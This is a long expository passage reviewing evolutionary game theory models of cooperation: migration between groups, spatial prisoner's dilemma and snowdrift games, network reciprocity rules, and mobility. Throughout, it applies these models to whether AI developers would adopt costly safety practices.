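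Bairagya and Chakraborty get cooperation from the opposite assumption, that defectors move more. Their example is *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, an ant species without queens. Some of its larger ants reproduce without doing any work, and these cheats migrate roughly a thousand times as often as the workers. A colony that loses its cheats can become a source of cooperators for another colony. The ants also attack strangers. In the model, residents kill the same fraction of arriving cooperators and defectors, but defectors die more often because they migrate more often. A population made up entirely of cooperators becomes stable if hostility is high enough and the difference in migration rates is large enough, but no amount of hostility makes it stable if the two types migrate equally often.

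### What happens when groups can refuse migrants

In the original model, every group must accept migrants. The sequel also includes a version in which groups can opt out, using an idea from an earlier puzzle, the evolutionary Kuramoto dilemma.

Antonioni and Cardillo (2016) devised that dilemma in *Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions*. Each player is an oscillator, like a clock hand turning at its own natural speed. All players benefit from being in step with their neighbours. A cooperator adjusts its speed towards theirs and incurs a cost that depends on how abruptly its speed changes. A defector keeps its own speed and waits for the others to adjust. In a well-mixed population, a lone defector gets as much synchrony as everyone else without the cost, so others copy it until nobody adjusts and each player turns at its own speed.

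When players interact only with their neighbours on a network, cooperation can survive if adjusting to them reduces a player's payoff only slightly. A stronger pull between neighbours helps at first, but it also increases the payoff lost with each adjustment, and past a certain point both cooperation and synchrony collapse. Yang, Zhou and Wu (2018), in *Kuramoto dilemma alleviated by optimizing connectivity and rationality*, found that having too many neighbours has a similar effect. Synchrony was greatest with an average of 18 neighbours when the penalty for adjusting was the lowest of the three they compared, and with an average of 7 when it was the highest.

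These results depend on how the players behave on their own. *Effect of chaotic agent dynamics on coevolution of cooperation and synchronization* (Chattopadhyay, Sadhukhan and Chakraborty, 2021) replaced the steady oscillators with chaotic units. Some cooperation then survived even when nearly every player was linked to every other.

In the Kuramoto dilemma, cooperators produce synchrony and universal defection destroys it, but in the migration model a population of only defectors is perfectly synchronised. This difference matters in the sequel, where groups can opt out of migration, because it keeps the Kuramoto payoffs. A group's payoff rises when its share of cooperators is similar to its neighbours', whether that share is high or low, and falls if migration keeps pushing the group off the course its own game would take. Each group then copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, either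 taking part in migration or staying out.

The simulations used 100 groups, 10% of which took part at the start, and the results are averages over 512 runs. Cooperation was always lower than when all groups had to take part, whatever the migration rate, the rewiring probability or the share of groups rewarded. An unrewarded group that opts out loses its only source of cooperators.

Rewarding more groups raised cooperation but reduced synchrony, because more of the chaotic groups then changed independently. The physicists multiplied the two measures and found that the product was highest when only some groups were rewarded. That is no reason to limit rewards to some groups if the goal is cooperation rather than synchrony.

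It is harder to say how much of the damage comes from the cost of migration, which could not exceed 0.02, against a benefit of up to 1. In the comparison runs, every group took part from the start, so there was no other behaviour to copy. Much of the harm may therefore have come from starting with few participants. Runs that started with the same 10% but had no cost would separate the two explanations. The ability to leave is also not always bad for cooperation. In *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (2022), individual players who could abandon harmful positions cooperated more when the population was sparse.

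For AI developers, the main weakness of the opt-out version is that it defines success as being in step with neighbouring markets. A careless market surrounded by equally careless ones would get the full benefit and have no reason to let careful developers in.

### Groups that exchange nothing

When the migration rate is zero, every unrewarded group should end in defection. If a tenth of the groups reward cooperators at the original level, cooperators should make up about half of those groups and so around 5% of the whole population, compared with 44% under strong mixing.

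For AI markets, this means that costly safety practices would last only in markets that rewarded them, no matter how fiercely developers competed in the others. Even a little exchange between markets would change this slightly, since a migration rate of 0.01 keeps a few cooperators, but only a few, in an unrewarded group if half of the migrants are cooperators.

### Who could pay developers for safety?

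A government or large customer could provide the reward. For example, a public agency might pay more for systems that outsiders had tested, or a state might subsidise the computing power used for monitoring.

By the averaging rule, if only one market in ten pays for a practice, that market has to pay more than ten times what the practice costs in a single market. How hard that is depends on the practice. Testing a model before release costs about the same whether the developer sells it in one country or fifty, so a premium from one large market might cover the whole bill. The cost of monitoring a model in use, however, rises with the number of users. A developer could also switch the monitoring off wherever nobody paid for it, which would decouple its markets for that practice.

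Developers can also choose where to do business, whereas in the model the one-tenth share of groups never changes. Li, Ge and Shi (2026), in *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources*, simulated players who compete for a fixed pool of resources and can move towards more successful players. When one region had twice the resources of the other and players moved readily, 96% ended up in the richer region. A market that paid well for safety might attract developers in the same way, and its reward would then affect more of them than the market's initial size suggests.

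Penalties are an alternative to rewards, and Sadhukhan and colleagues mention punishing players who defect against cooperators. But the design of a penalty matters, and under the averaging rule this one can't get cooperation started. When cooperators are rare, defectors mostly meet one another and almost never incur the penalty, while each cooperator still loses 0.1 to nearly everyone it meets. A fine for undercutting careful rivals might protect a safety practice that most developers had already adopted, but it would do very little for the first adopter.

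A penalty for skipping the practice that applies whatever rivals do is much more powerful than the reward. Like the reward, it must exceed the cost of cooperating when averaged over all groups. With the reward, cooperation stops short of 100% because the reward matters less as cooperators become common and meet fewer defectors. The penalty gives cooperators the same advantage however many of them there are, so under strong mixing the equation leads to full cooperation in every group, including those that impose no penalty.

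## When do clusters of cooperators survive in the spatial prisoner's dilemma?

Rewards and penalties need someone to fund or enforce them. In an older family of models, cooperation can last without either. Each point of the network holds a single player rather than a whole group, and cooperators survive because they are clustered and mostly meet one another. Theorists call this network reciprocity. It would sustain cooperation among AI developers without rewards or penalties, provided that they compete with and copy one another in the right pattern.

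### Cooperators on a chessboard

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a grid like a very large chessboard, with one player on each square. *Necessity and Chance*, the outline of a 1994 lecture by May, describes the rules. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and remembers nothing. In every round it plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself, and adds up the payoffs. Then all the players update simultaneously, each copying whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. Chance plays no part after the starting arrangement.

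The payoffs are R = 1 and S = P = 0, so only T varies. (Papers on this model usually write b for T, but this b is not the benefit b.) Setting S equal to P makes this a borderline prisoner's dilemma, but May reports that a slightly higher P makes no qualitative difference.

One can work out who gains ground by counting how many cooperators each player meets.

| Situation | Best cooperator nearby | Best defector nearby | Who gains ground |
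|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator among defectors | 1 | T | Defectors |
| Two-by-two block of cooperators among defectors | 4 | 2T | Cooperators if T < 2 |
| Straight border between large clusters | 6 | 3T | Cooperators if T < 2 |
| Corner of a large block of defectors | 9 | 5T | Defectors if T > 1.8 |

A lone cooperator scores 1, from playing itself, and disappears after one round. Cooperators in a two-by-two block score 4 each, because each meets the other three and itself. A defector can touch at most two of them, so the block grows as long as T is below 2. Defectors advance at corners, where one of them can touch five cooperators. If T is above 1.8, that defector outscores even a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

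When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors can each invade the other's territory, but neither takes over. Clusters grow, collide and break up, while the share of cooperators stays close to 31.8% from almost any starting arrangement. May derives this figure (12 ln 2 − 8) for the symmetrical patterns that grow from a single defector, but says he does not know why it also fits irregular ones. *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, a textbook chapter with code for the model, reproduces the shifting clusters with T = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start.

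May finds it reasonable for players to play against themselves if each represents an organised group, though the idea sounds odd. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, leaves out self-play. Cooperators and defectors can then both advance only when T is between 1.6 and about 1.67, a range a third as wide as with self-play, and about 30% of players cooperate. Below 1.6, cooperators hold most of the board. Above about 1.67, defectors hold most of it, although some clusters of cooperators can survive.

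In the migration dilemma, then, a cooperator who enters defecting territory alone does not survive, but several who arrive together can take it over. Nowak describes a formation of ten cooperators, called a walker, that crosses a board full of defectors without breaking up. The players stay where they are, but the pattern moves because squares ahead of it switch to cooperation and squares behind it switch back to defection. When two walkers collide, cooperation can spread rapidly.

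Clustering also makes a great difference in the mild prisoner's dilemma that Sadhukhan and colleagues used, where T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. Cooperators die out when a well-mixed group plays this game. On May's board, however, each cooperator in a two-by-two block would score 3.5 and no defector beside the block would score more than 2.2, so the block would grow without any reward.

### What if players change one at a time?

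Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that real societies have no global clock that makes everyone update at once. They started with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 board. When all players updated together, they got the same carpet-like pattern as Nowak and May. When at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They found the same collapse whenever the starting arrangement contained at least one defector.

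Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. By May's account, they placed the players irregularly, let chance influence who won each square, and updated the squares one at a time. The carpet-like patterns disappeared, but cooperators and defectors still persisted together over a broad range of T.

The two results are compatible. The pattern that Huberman and Glance reproduced occurs when T is between 1.8 and 2, which is almost too high for cooperators to expand. Nowak explains that random timing makes the borders between clusters ragged, which favours defectors. Cooperators should therefore disappear first at the highest values of T they could otherwise survive. They can still spread at lower values, and Nowak shows a three-by-three block of cooperators invading a world of defectors under one-at-a-time updating with T = 1.59.

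Huberman and Glance also let players act on out-of-date scores, and more cooperation survived when the delay was longer. Of these versions, one-at-a-time updating with some delay is probably the closest to the situation of AI developers, who learn only later how a rival's choice turned out.

### The rule b/c > k

The thresholds so far hold only for one kind of board. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published a much more general rule, that selection favours cooperation if

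b/c > k

where k is the degree, the number of neighbours each player has. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour and gives each of them b. To say that selection "favours" cooperation means that one cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a better than 1/N chance of eventually taking over the population. A chance of exactly 1/N is what it would have if behaviour made no difference.

The rule assumes death-birth updating, in which a randomly chosen player dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant place, with the more successful ones more likely to fill it. If the players are companies, "dying" can mean that one of them drops its current practice and copies a neighbour. The rule also assumes weak selection, meaning the game has only a small effect on each player's success.

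Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, give the ingredients for a short derivation. Because behaviour spreads between neighbours, neighbours tend to be alike. If a share x of the whole population cooperates, the chance that a given neighbour cooperates is

- next to a cooperator: x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1)
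- next to a defector: x(k − 2)/(k − 1)

The probability that a given neighbour cooperates is higher for a cooperator than for a defector by 1/(k − 1). When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacant place, both have received the same benefit from the player who died, and each has k − 1 other neighbours. Among those, the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which is worth b. But cooperating reduces its payoff by c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator's average payoff therefore exceeds the defector's by b − kc, which is positive when b/c > k.

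Clustering gives cooperators the benefit of one extra cooperating neighbour, however many neighbours they have, but the cost of cooperating rises with each neighbour. The unrewarded game in the migration model has b/c = 11, which is high enough for cooperation on a large network where everyone has up to ten neighbours.

The number k only roughly predicts the b/c that cooperators need to survive. Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013), in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation*, simulated players who collected payoffs over a lifetime and could lose their place to a neighbour of the other type. When nobody moved, cooperators needed b/c above about 2.9 on a line, where k is 2, and above about 6.1 on a square grid, where k is 4. On the line, cooperators always died out if only the payoff from the latest encounter counted.

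### Why the order of events matters

In birth-death updating, a successful player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. This rule removes the advantage of clustering. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) finds that on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, weak selection never favours cooperation under birth-death updating, whatever the starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

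Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, explains why death-birth updating favours cooperation more than birth-death updating does. Under birth-death updating, neighbouring cooperators and defectors compete to reproduce into each other's places, so a cooperator has been helping its own competitor. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant place between them and are usually not neighbours, so most of the cooperator's help has gone to others. In a tutorial from the same year, *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Hauert compares three update rules across a wider family of games and finds that death-birth updating promotes cooperation most.

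Death-birth updating roughly corresponds to an AI company reviewing its safety practices and looking to its rivals for better ones. Birth-death updating roughly corresponds to a company growing rich by skipping precautions, buying a smaller rival and imposing its own habits there. Clustering would offer little protection against that. Both kinds of model assume that players copy success, which people in experiments don't reliably do.

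### Networks with hubs

Some AI developers have more connections than others. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco showed in 2005 that networks with a few very well-connected players, or hubs, can be much better for cooperation than networks where every player has the same number of connections. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* summarises this line of work and reports that hubs help cooperation in several social dilemmas when payoffs alone determine success.

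Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1. If the hub and all its neighbours cooperate, the hub earns 20. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns only 3.3, so any player who can see both will copy the hub. A hub that defects while all its neighbours cooperate earns 22 at first, but the neighbours copy it too. As they switch to defection, its earnings fall towards zero, and it can then copy a cooperating neighbour that earns more from its own other neighbours.

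Cooperating hubs have this advantage because players compare total payoffs. If players compare their average payoff per neighbour instead, the cooperating hub earns 1 and the defector 1.1, and networks with hubs behave much like regular ones. Similarly, the effect of hubs among AI developers may depend on whether a small developer deciding whom to imitate looks at a large developer's total revenue or its profit margin. Hubs may also have a different effect in a race where the first to finish takes most of the prize, because that is a different game.

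Links can differ in strength as well as number. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree" on networks where every player's links have the same total strength. A developer that has five rivals but competes mainly with one would presumably count as having fewer than five.

### When clustering gets in the way

Clustering doesn't benefit cooperators in every social dilemma. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. A clear road is worth b to each driver. Shovelling costs c, split equally if both shovel. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0. As long as b is greater than c, a driver would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, so T > R > S > P. Chicken, one of the games Sadhukhan and colleagues tried in their rewarded groups, has the same ranking.

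In the snowdrift game, cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. Their share settles at (b − c)/(b − c/2), where b is the value of a clear road and c is the effort of shovelling it. If c is half of b, two thirds of the population end up cooperating. Since a network can keep cooperators from dying out in the harsher prisoner's dilemma, one would expect it to help them even more here.

Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. EvoLudo's tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations* also cautions against assuming that spatial structure always helps. In the snowdrift game, the better response to a neighbour is to do the opposite of what it does. Cooperators therefore form thin branches rather than compact blocks. This leaves them exposed to defectors on most sides, and they can end up meeting defectors more often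 than they meet other cooperators.

The size and even the direction of a grid's effect on cooperation depend on when players update their strategies. In one of EvoLudo's examples, each player cooperates with its own probability. When all players updated at once, those on a grid cooperated about 10% of the time, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population. When they updated one at a time, the grid raised cooperation. Death-birth updating also removes nearly all of the grid's harm to cooperation, according to Hauert's tutorial.

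This matters for AI developers if, as Han and colleagues suggested, skipping a precaution endangers the developer itself. A company is playing a snowdrift game if it would rather build a safeguard at its own expense than have nobody build it. It is tempted to wait for a rival to do the work, for example by developing and publishing a good test for dangerous capabilities. Some developers would cooperate without any clustering, and dividing them into tight clusters could reduce the amount of safety work.

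### A few developers in one market

The rule b/c > k holds when the population is much larger than the number of neighbours. A handful of AI developers doesn't fit that description. Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), derived the condition for a population of any size N under death-birth updating and weak selection:

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

The network has to look the same from every player's position, and any two players must be able to swap places without changing it. A ring meets this requirement, as does a network in which everyone faces everyone. If N/k, the number of players divided by the number of neighbors each player has, is 2 or less, no positive ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to favor cooperation.

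The formula gives these minimum values of b/c:

| Number of players | 2 neighbours each | 3 neighbours each | 4 neighbours each | Everyone faces everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | impossible | – | impossible |
| 6 | 4 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6 | 16 | impossible |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6 | impossible |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 | impossible |

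Taylor and colleagues checked the formula by simulating networks of 6 to 20 players with three neighbours each. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of population size and b/c. The formula accurately predicted when a cooperator would do better than chance.

Cooperation among six players on a ring can succeed only if b/c is above 4, which the game in the migration model easily satisfies. If all six play one another, cooperation can't succeed at any ratio. Suppose three of them cooperate. Each cooperator meets the other two cooperators and earns 2b − 5c, while each defector meets all three and earns 3b. The defectors earn b + 5c more, so raising b only widens the gap.

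If the leading AI developers all sell the same kind of general-purpose model to the same customers worldwide, they are in the right-hand column. Network reciprocity then can't help the first to adopt a costly safety practice, because every developer faces every other, so no cluster can shelter cooperators from defectors. Adding developers to that market doesn't help, since the condition fails for any number of players who all face one another. With only four developers, it fails even on a ring.

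Cooperation would have a better chance if the market split into niches. Suppose one developer competed mainly over coding tools and medical software, the next over medical software and education, and so on round a ring of six or more. Each would then have two main rivals, and a safety practice could spread from neighbour to neighbour if its benefit to each rival was more than four times its cost. That threshold is still hard to meet, because much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to the public, and b includes only what rival developers receive.

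Counting each company's deployed systems as separate players would raise N but wouldn't help, because the formula assumes that players change independently, and systems from the same company don't.

An "impossible" entry means that the game gives a lone cooperator no advantage, though cooperation can still take over by luck. With six players and no selection, one cooperator would take over one time in six, and weak selection against it lowers that chance only slightly. The calculation leaves out contracts, regulation and promises that depend on what others do. Developers in a single market need something like these because they can't rely on their position in the network.

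### Competing with some, copying others

In the models so far, players copy the same neighbours they play against. AI developers could easily have two different networks, one of companies they compete with and another of companies whose practices they study. A small medical-AI company might compete only with other medical-AI companies while copying OpenAI's safety testing.

Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out what happens in a large population when the two networks differ. Each player plays against h others and can copy g others, and l of them are in both sets. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, selection favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if

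b/c > hg/l

When the networks are identical, h, g and l all equal k, and the condition is again b/c > k. If each player has four opponents and four role models, b/c has to exceed 4 when all four opponents are also role models, 8 when only two are, and 16 when only one is. If none are, selection never favours cooperation.

This is because copying makes players alike. A cooperator's role models are more likely than average to be cooperators, but opponents it never copies are no more likely to cooperate than anyone else. It therefore benefits from clustering only through opponents who are also its role models. Simulations with 100 and 500 players agreed well with the rule after a small correction for population size. They also confirmed that swapping h and g makes no difference, so having many role models hinders cooperation as much as having many opponents.

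Taylor and colleagues analyze a small population with two networks, one for who plays whom and one for who copies whom. Their general formula replaces 1/k with the chance that the next player to copy a cooperator is one it has just helped. With six players, that chance has to be more than one in three. But it is always one in five if all six play one another equally, no matter who copies whom, or if all six copy one another equally, no matter who plays whom.

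Network reciprocity therefore cannot work among a few developers if they all compete in a single world market, or if each learns equally from every other. The spread of safety frameworks suggests that the leading companies copy their direct rivals, so the network of who competes with whom overlaps heavily with the network of who learns from whom. But each network probably links almost all of these companies, which makes network reciprocity unlikely among them.

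Cooperation is easier to sustain in the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that in a large population, selection can favour cooperators even if players never copy their opponents, provided that b is more than 1.25 times c. Having more role models than opponents also helps cooperation in this game. If developers bear enough of the risk themselves to want a safeguard even when no rival helps pay for it, learning from many other companies need not undermine cooperation.

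## Does movement between groups help or harm cooperation?

Network reciprocity depends on players keeping the same neighbours. If they keep changing places, the population comes to resemble a well-mixed one, in which defectors win. Yet movement increases cooperation in many simulations, and the effect depends largely on why the players move. In most of these models, individual players move around a board or an open plane, and a player's "group" is whoever is nearby.

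### Random movement

In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon (2007) put players on a 100-by-100 board with some empty squares. Each player plays against its four nearest neighbours, with T = 1.4, R = 1 and S = P = 0, and copies a neighbour that scored higher than it did. It also picks an adjacent square at random and, if the square is empty, moves there with probability m. This probability doesn't depend on the player's strategy or latest payoff.

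When players copied first and moved afterwards, a little movement was best for cooperation. With m at 0.1, more players cooperated over a broad range of densities than when nobody moved, and cooperation peaked when about 75% of the squares were occupied. But with 70% of the squares occupied, cooperation died out once m exceeded about a third.

A little movement helps cooperation by letting clusters of cooperators grow past empty squares, which would otherwise block them. Wandering defectors can also run into a cluster and switch to cooperation, according to *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015). On a sparse board, however, only the empty squares protect small clusters, so any movement lets defectors in.

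The results changed when players moved before copying. With only 24% of the squares occupied, more movement turned universal defection into universal cooperation. Two cooperators could even take over a board of defectors, and were more likely to do so the more everyone moved. Vainstein and colleagues explain that a cooperator gains by moving away from its last partner. After playing a defector, it may get away before it can compare scores and copy its exploiter. After playing another cooperator, it has a good score and may land next to a defector with a lower one, which could then copy it.

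In *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players*, Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues (2009) simulated 1,000 players on an open plane. Each player plays everyone within a distance of 1 and, at every step, moves a fixed distance in a new random direction. When players move, either cooperators or defectors always take over completely. With the temptation to defect set at T = 1.1, every run ended in full cooperation at the lowest speeds, but none did at about 0.05 per step. Above about 0.1, cooperation never survived, however small the temptation.

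These speeds are low. A player moving 0.05 per step in random directions takes about 400 steps to drift a distance of 1 and keeps nearly all its neighbours from one step to the next. Cooperation evidently fails at speeds far too low for players to meet a completely different set of neighbours at each step, although Meloni and colleagues attribute the collapse to fast players doing so.

At a speed of 0.01, cooperation did best with between 0.9 and 3 players per unit of area, which gives each player about 3 to 9 neighbours. It disappeared at about 7 players per unit of area, or 22 neighbours each. Cooperators in a sparse population rarely meet often enough to form clusters. When the population is crowded, nearly everyone in a neighbourhood plays everyone else, so it behaves like a well-mixed group.

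However, *Evolution of Cooperation among Mobile Agents* (2010) finds that, in a similar model, cooperation can peak when agents move at an intermediate speed rather than a slower one.

### Moving towards better payoffs

Players who can choose a destination do much better than players who move at random. Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, used a 49-by-49 board with T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0. Before copying anyone, a player works out what it would earn on each empty square up to five squares away in any direction, and moves to the best one if it would earn more there than on its current square.

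They tested this rule under conditions that strongly favoured defection. About 80% of the squares were empty, and everyone started as a defector. At each step, about 5% of cooperators turned into defectors at random, but only 0.25% of defectors turned into cooperators, and about 5% of players moved to random squares. In one typical run, defection prevailed for almost 20,000 steps. Then a few neighbouring players happened to become cooperators at the same time, their cluster grew, and cooperators soon made up a large majority. All 50 runs ended with a high level of cooperation. When behaviour changed at random, neither copying nor payoff-seeking movement could produce high cooperation alone.

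Everyone earns more next to cooperators, so two cooperators who meet both want to stay, while a cooperator who meets a defector wants to leave. If a defector gets into a cluster, the cooperators around it move away and the cluster splits into smaller ones. The defector ends up at the edge of one of these, where it often copies the cooperators next to it, who score higher because they have more neighbours who cooperate.

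This requires players to know what they would earn in places they have never been. That is a demanding assumption for animals, but less so for AI developers, which can study their prospective rivals before entering a market.

Crowding can be harmless when agents choose where to move, although it ruined cooperation among agents that wandered at random. *The Role of Space, Density and Migration in Social Dilemmas* (Bara, Santos and Turrini, 2023) models a city in which cooperators pay to clean their own and adjacent squares. Defectors save money by polluting, and their pollution can spread further than a cooperator's cleaning. Everyone moves to the least polluted empty square within range. A lone cooperator stays put because its own square is as clean as any other. A lone defector that can see far enough keeps moving because its own square is always the most polluted. A nearby cooperator attracts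 the defector, but the defector's pollution encourages the cooperator to move away. In the simulations, migration stabilised cooperation in dense populations by letting cooperators gather.

Other models replace individual players with densities that spread through space like chemicals. Bara and colleagues note that in such models with directed migration, cooperators attract everyone and defectors repel everyone. This movement can break an even mixture of the two types into patches, but patches don't always mean more cooperation. *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a resource that cooperators produce at a cost and everyone consumes. When patches formed because defectors wandered at random much faster than cooperators, cooperation and the resource both tended to increase. When patches formed because cooperators moved strongly toward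 places where the resource was plentiful, both tended to decrease.

Crowding may be part of the reason. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches and let them learn by trial and error whether to stay or move. When only the cooperators learned, they clustered where the resource was richest. Total welfare was 1,759, compared with 2,199 under random movement, because losses from crowding rose by about 500 while the benefit from the resource rose by only about 70. Penalizing players during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the lost welfare. No player could switch type, so the experiment doesn't test whether clustering helps cooperation spread. Helbing and Yu's model leaves out the harm from crowding, since on their board a cooperator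 always gains from having another cooperator next to it.

Uneven resources can also intensify competition. In Li and colleagues' model, players flock to the richer of two regions, and each competes for a fixed resource with low or high effort. High effort takes a larger share from others without producing anything. For the same total resources, players chose high effort more often when the regions' resources differed greatly than when they were similar. So a market that paid much more than the rest for safety might attract careful developers and then make them compete harder with one another. The effect of movement itself is unclear, because Li and colleagues describe the same simulations as showing both that allowing movement strongly reduces high effort and that it leads to high effort.

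### Leaving defectors

Leaving a bad partner takes less knowledge than finding a good one. In a model that Athena Aktipis published in 2004, cooperators always cooperate and move away after a partner defects, so they don't need to recognise defectors in advance. Aktipis (2015) recalls in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that they did better than every other type in the simulation, including players who copied their partner's last move.

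In earlier models, movement favoured defectors, who could exploit one partner and leave for the next before anyone retaliated. Aktipis points out that in her model, as in one of those earlier ones, defectors did better only when they lost little by finding a new partner. The option to leave also increases cooperation in repeated games without a spatial layout, according to *Repeated games with partner choice*.

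A cooperator who walks away gives up what it could have earned by staying. *The opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) finds that leaving works less well when the population is sparse or players make mistakes. Cooperators who never left regularly outcompeted those who did when only these two types were present.

In *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011), players also have very little information. Two neighbours on a half-empty board play each other. If one exploits the other, the victim moves to a random empty square within range, and if both defect, one of them moves. Only a few small clusters of cooperators survived without these moves, but with them cooperators took over under a wide range of conditions, as long as players played enough games before copying one another.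 When players copied too soon, defectors converted most of the cooperators before the cooperators could gather. Defectors also drove one another away, so many ended up alone with nobody to exploit, and switched to cooperation when they reached a large cluster of cooperators. Short moves worked slightly better than moves to anywhere on the board.

Long moves matter more when the temptation to defect is high. In the model of Ichinose, Saito and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive long-range migration promotes cooperation under tempting conditions*, players have up to eight neighbours, 30% of the squares are occupied, and the furthest a player can jump is

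(number of defectors nearby / 8)^α × d

rounded to a whole number of squares. Here d is the longest possible jump, and a smaller α makes players more sensitive to defectors. With d = 8 and α = 1/3, a single defector nearby is enough for a jump of up to four squares.

At T = 3.5, cooperators died out when players took random single steps, and also when they moved away from defectors one square at a time. With α = 1/3 and jumps of up to 8 squares, 90% of players cooperated, and with jumps of up to 24 squares, 92% did. A cooperator that moves only one square often stays within reach of the defector it is fleeing, while a long jump may land it among other cooperators. (At this T, a cooperator and a defector earn 3.5 between them and two cooperators only 2, so more cooperation doesn't necessarily make the players better off overall.)

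As in Vainstein and colleagues' model, moving before copying was important. Even when everyone started as a defector, cooperation could take over if players very occasionally switched behaviour at random. Because players moved first, a new cooperator had a chance to escape the defectors around it before comparing its payoff with theirs.

When the temptation to defect was mild (T = 1.5), random single steps led to full cooperation, but long jumps away from defectors led to only about 92%. The jumps had separated the two types so completely that the remaining defectors had no cooperators nearby to copy.

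Leaving is therefore a poor answer to the migration dilemma. It protects cooperators, but it can also keep them out of places where cooperation hasn't spread yet. If one careless AI developer could cause a worldwide disaster, a market that every careful developer had left would still endanger everyone.

Separation also may not last if defectors can follow cooperators. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) let the tendencies to move and to cooperate evolve together. Cooperation survived, but as a continuing chase between cooperators and defectors.

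Players may be able to avoid defectors without meeting them first. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration*, Cong, Wu and colleagues (2012) had players leave neighbourhoods whose members had a poor record of cooperating. This increased cooperation when the population was fairly dense and the temptation to defect was not very large.

*Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (Kroumi, 2025) models a population of many separate groups in which cooperators' offspring are more likely to migrate when more of the parent's group defects. Each offspring replaces a random member of its parent's group or, if it migrates, of a randomly chosen group. All offspring have the same basic chance of migrating. Cooperators' offspring have an additional chance proportional to (1 − y)^γ, where y is the share of cooperators in the parent's group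 and γ is cooperators' tolerance of defectors. If half the group defects, this additional chance is half its maximum when γ is 1 and an eighth when γ is 3.

When the basic migration rate is very low and selection is weak, this additional migration changes a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population in proportion to

(2 − γ) / [6γ(γ + 1)]

Movement between groups helps cooperation when γ is below 2 and harms it when γ is above 2. The harm is at most about a fifth of the benefit at γ = 1. If the basic migration rate is very high, the effect disappears because the population is already well mixed.

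Kroumi explains the benefit by saying that sensitive cooperators escape early and cluster together. The equations suggest a simpler reason, which is that a new cooperator increases cooperation only if it replaces a defector. It does more good by leaving a group with more cooperators than average, where it would probably replace another cooperator, and by staying in a group with fewer. Sensitive cooperators leave both kinds of group, but tolerant ones leave mainly those with fewer cooperators, where they would have been most useful.

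### Why random movement helps in the group model

In Sadhukhan and colleagues' model, the unrewarded groups had more cooperators when more members moved at random. In Meloni and colleagues' model, where agents move on a plane, even slow random movement could end cooperation. The results differ because cooperators are protected in different ways in the two models.

In models set on a board or a plane without rewards, cooperators survive because they are near other cooperators, and too much random movement separates them. Random migration between groups has a similar effect. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* explains that it makes groups more alike, while migration in response to poor conditions sorts cooperators from defectors. In Sadhukhan and colleagues' model, cooperators don't need this sorting, because a reward protects them in some groups and compulsory migration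 spreads them to the others. Without any reward, the same random migration would not help them.

Random movement can nevertheless help on Vainstein and colleagues' board, where nobody receives a reward. In a well-mixed group, a defector always earns more than a cooperator, but on a board, a cooperator inside a cluster of cooperators can earn more than a defector outside it. If movement then brings the two together, the defector may switch to cooperating.

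AI developers could be in either situation. If governments or customers pay for safety in some markets, even indiscriminate movement between markets could spread safety practices. But if careful developers survive only because they deal mainly with one another, indiscriminate movement of developers or their staff could weaken them.

The table compares the conditions under which each kind of movement helps cooperation.

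| Kind of movement | Helps when | Fails or does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on a board (Vainstein and colleagues) | The board is fairly full and moves are rare, or players move before they copy | Players copy first and the board is sparse or moves are frequent |
| Random, on a plane (Meloni and colleagues) | Players are slow and have about 3 to 9 neighbours | Speed exceeds about 0.1, or players have more than about 22 neighbours |
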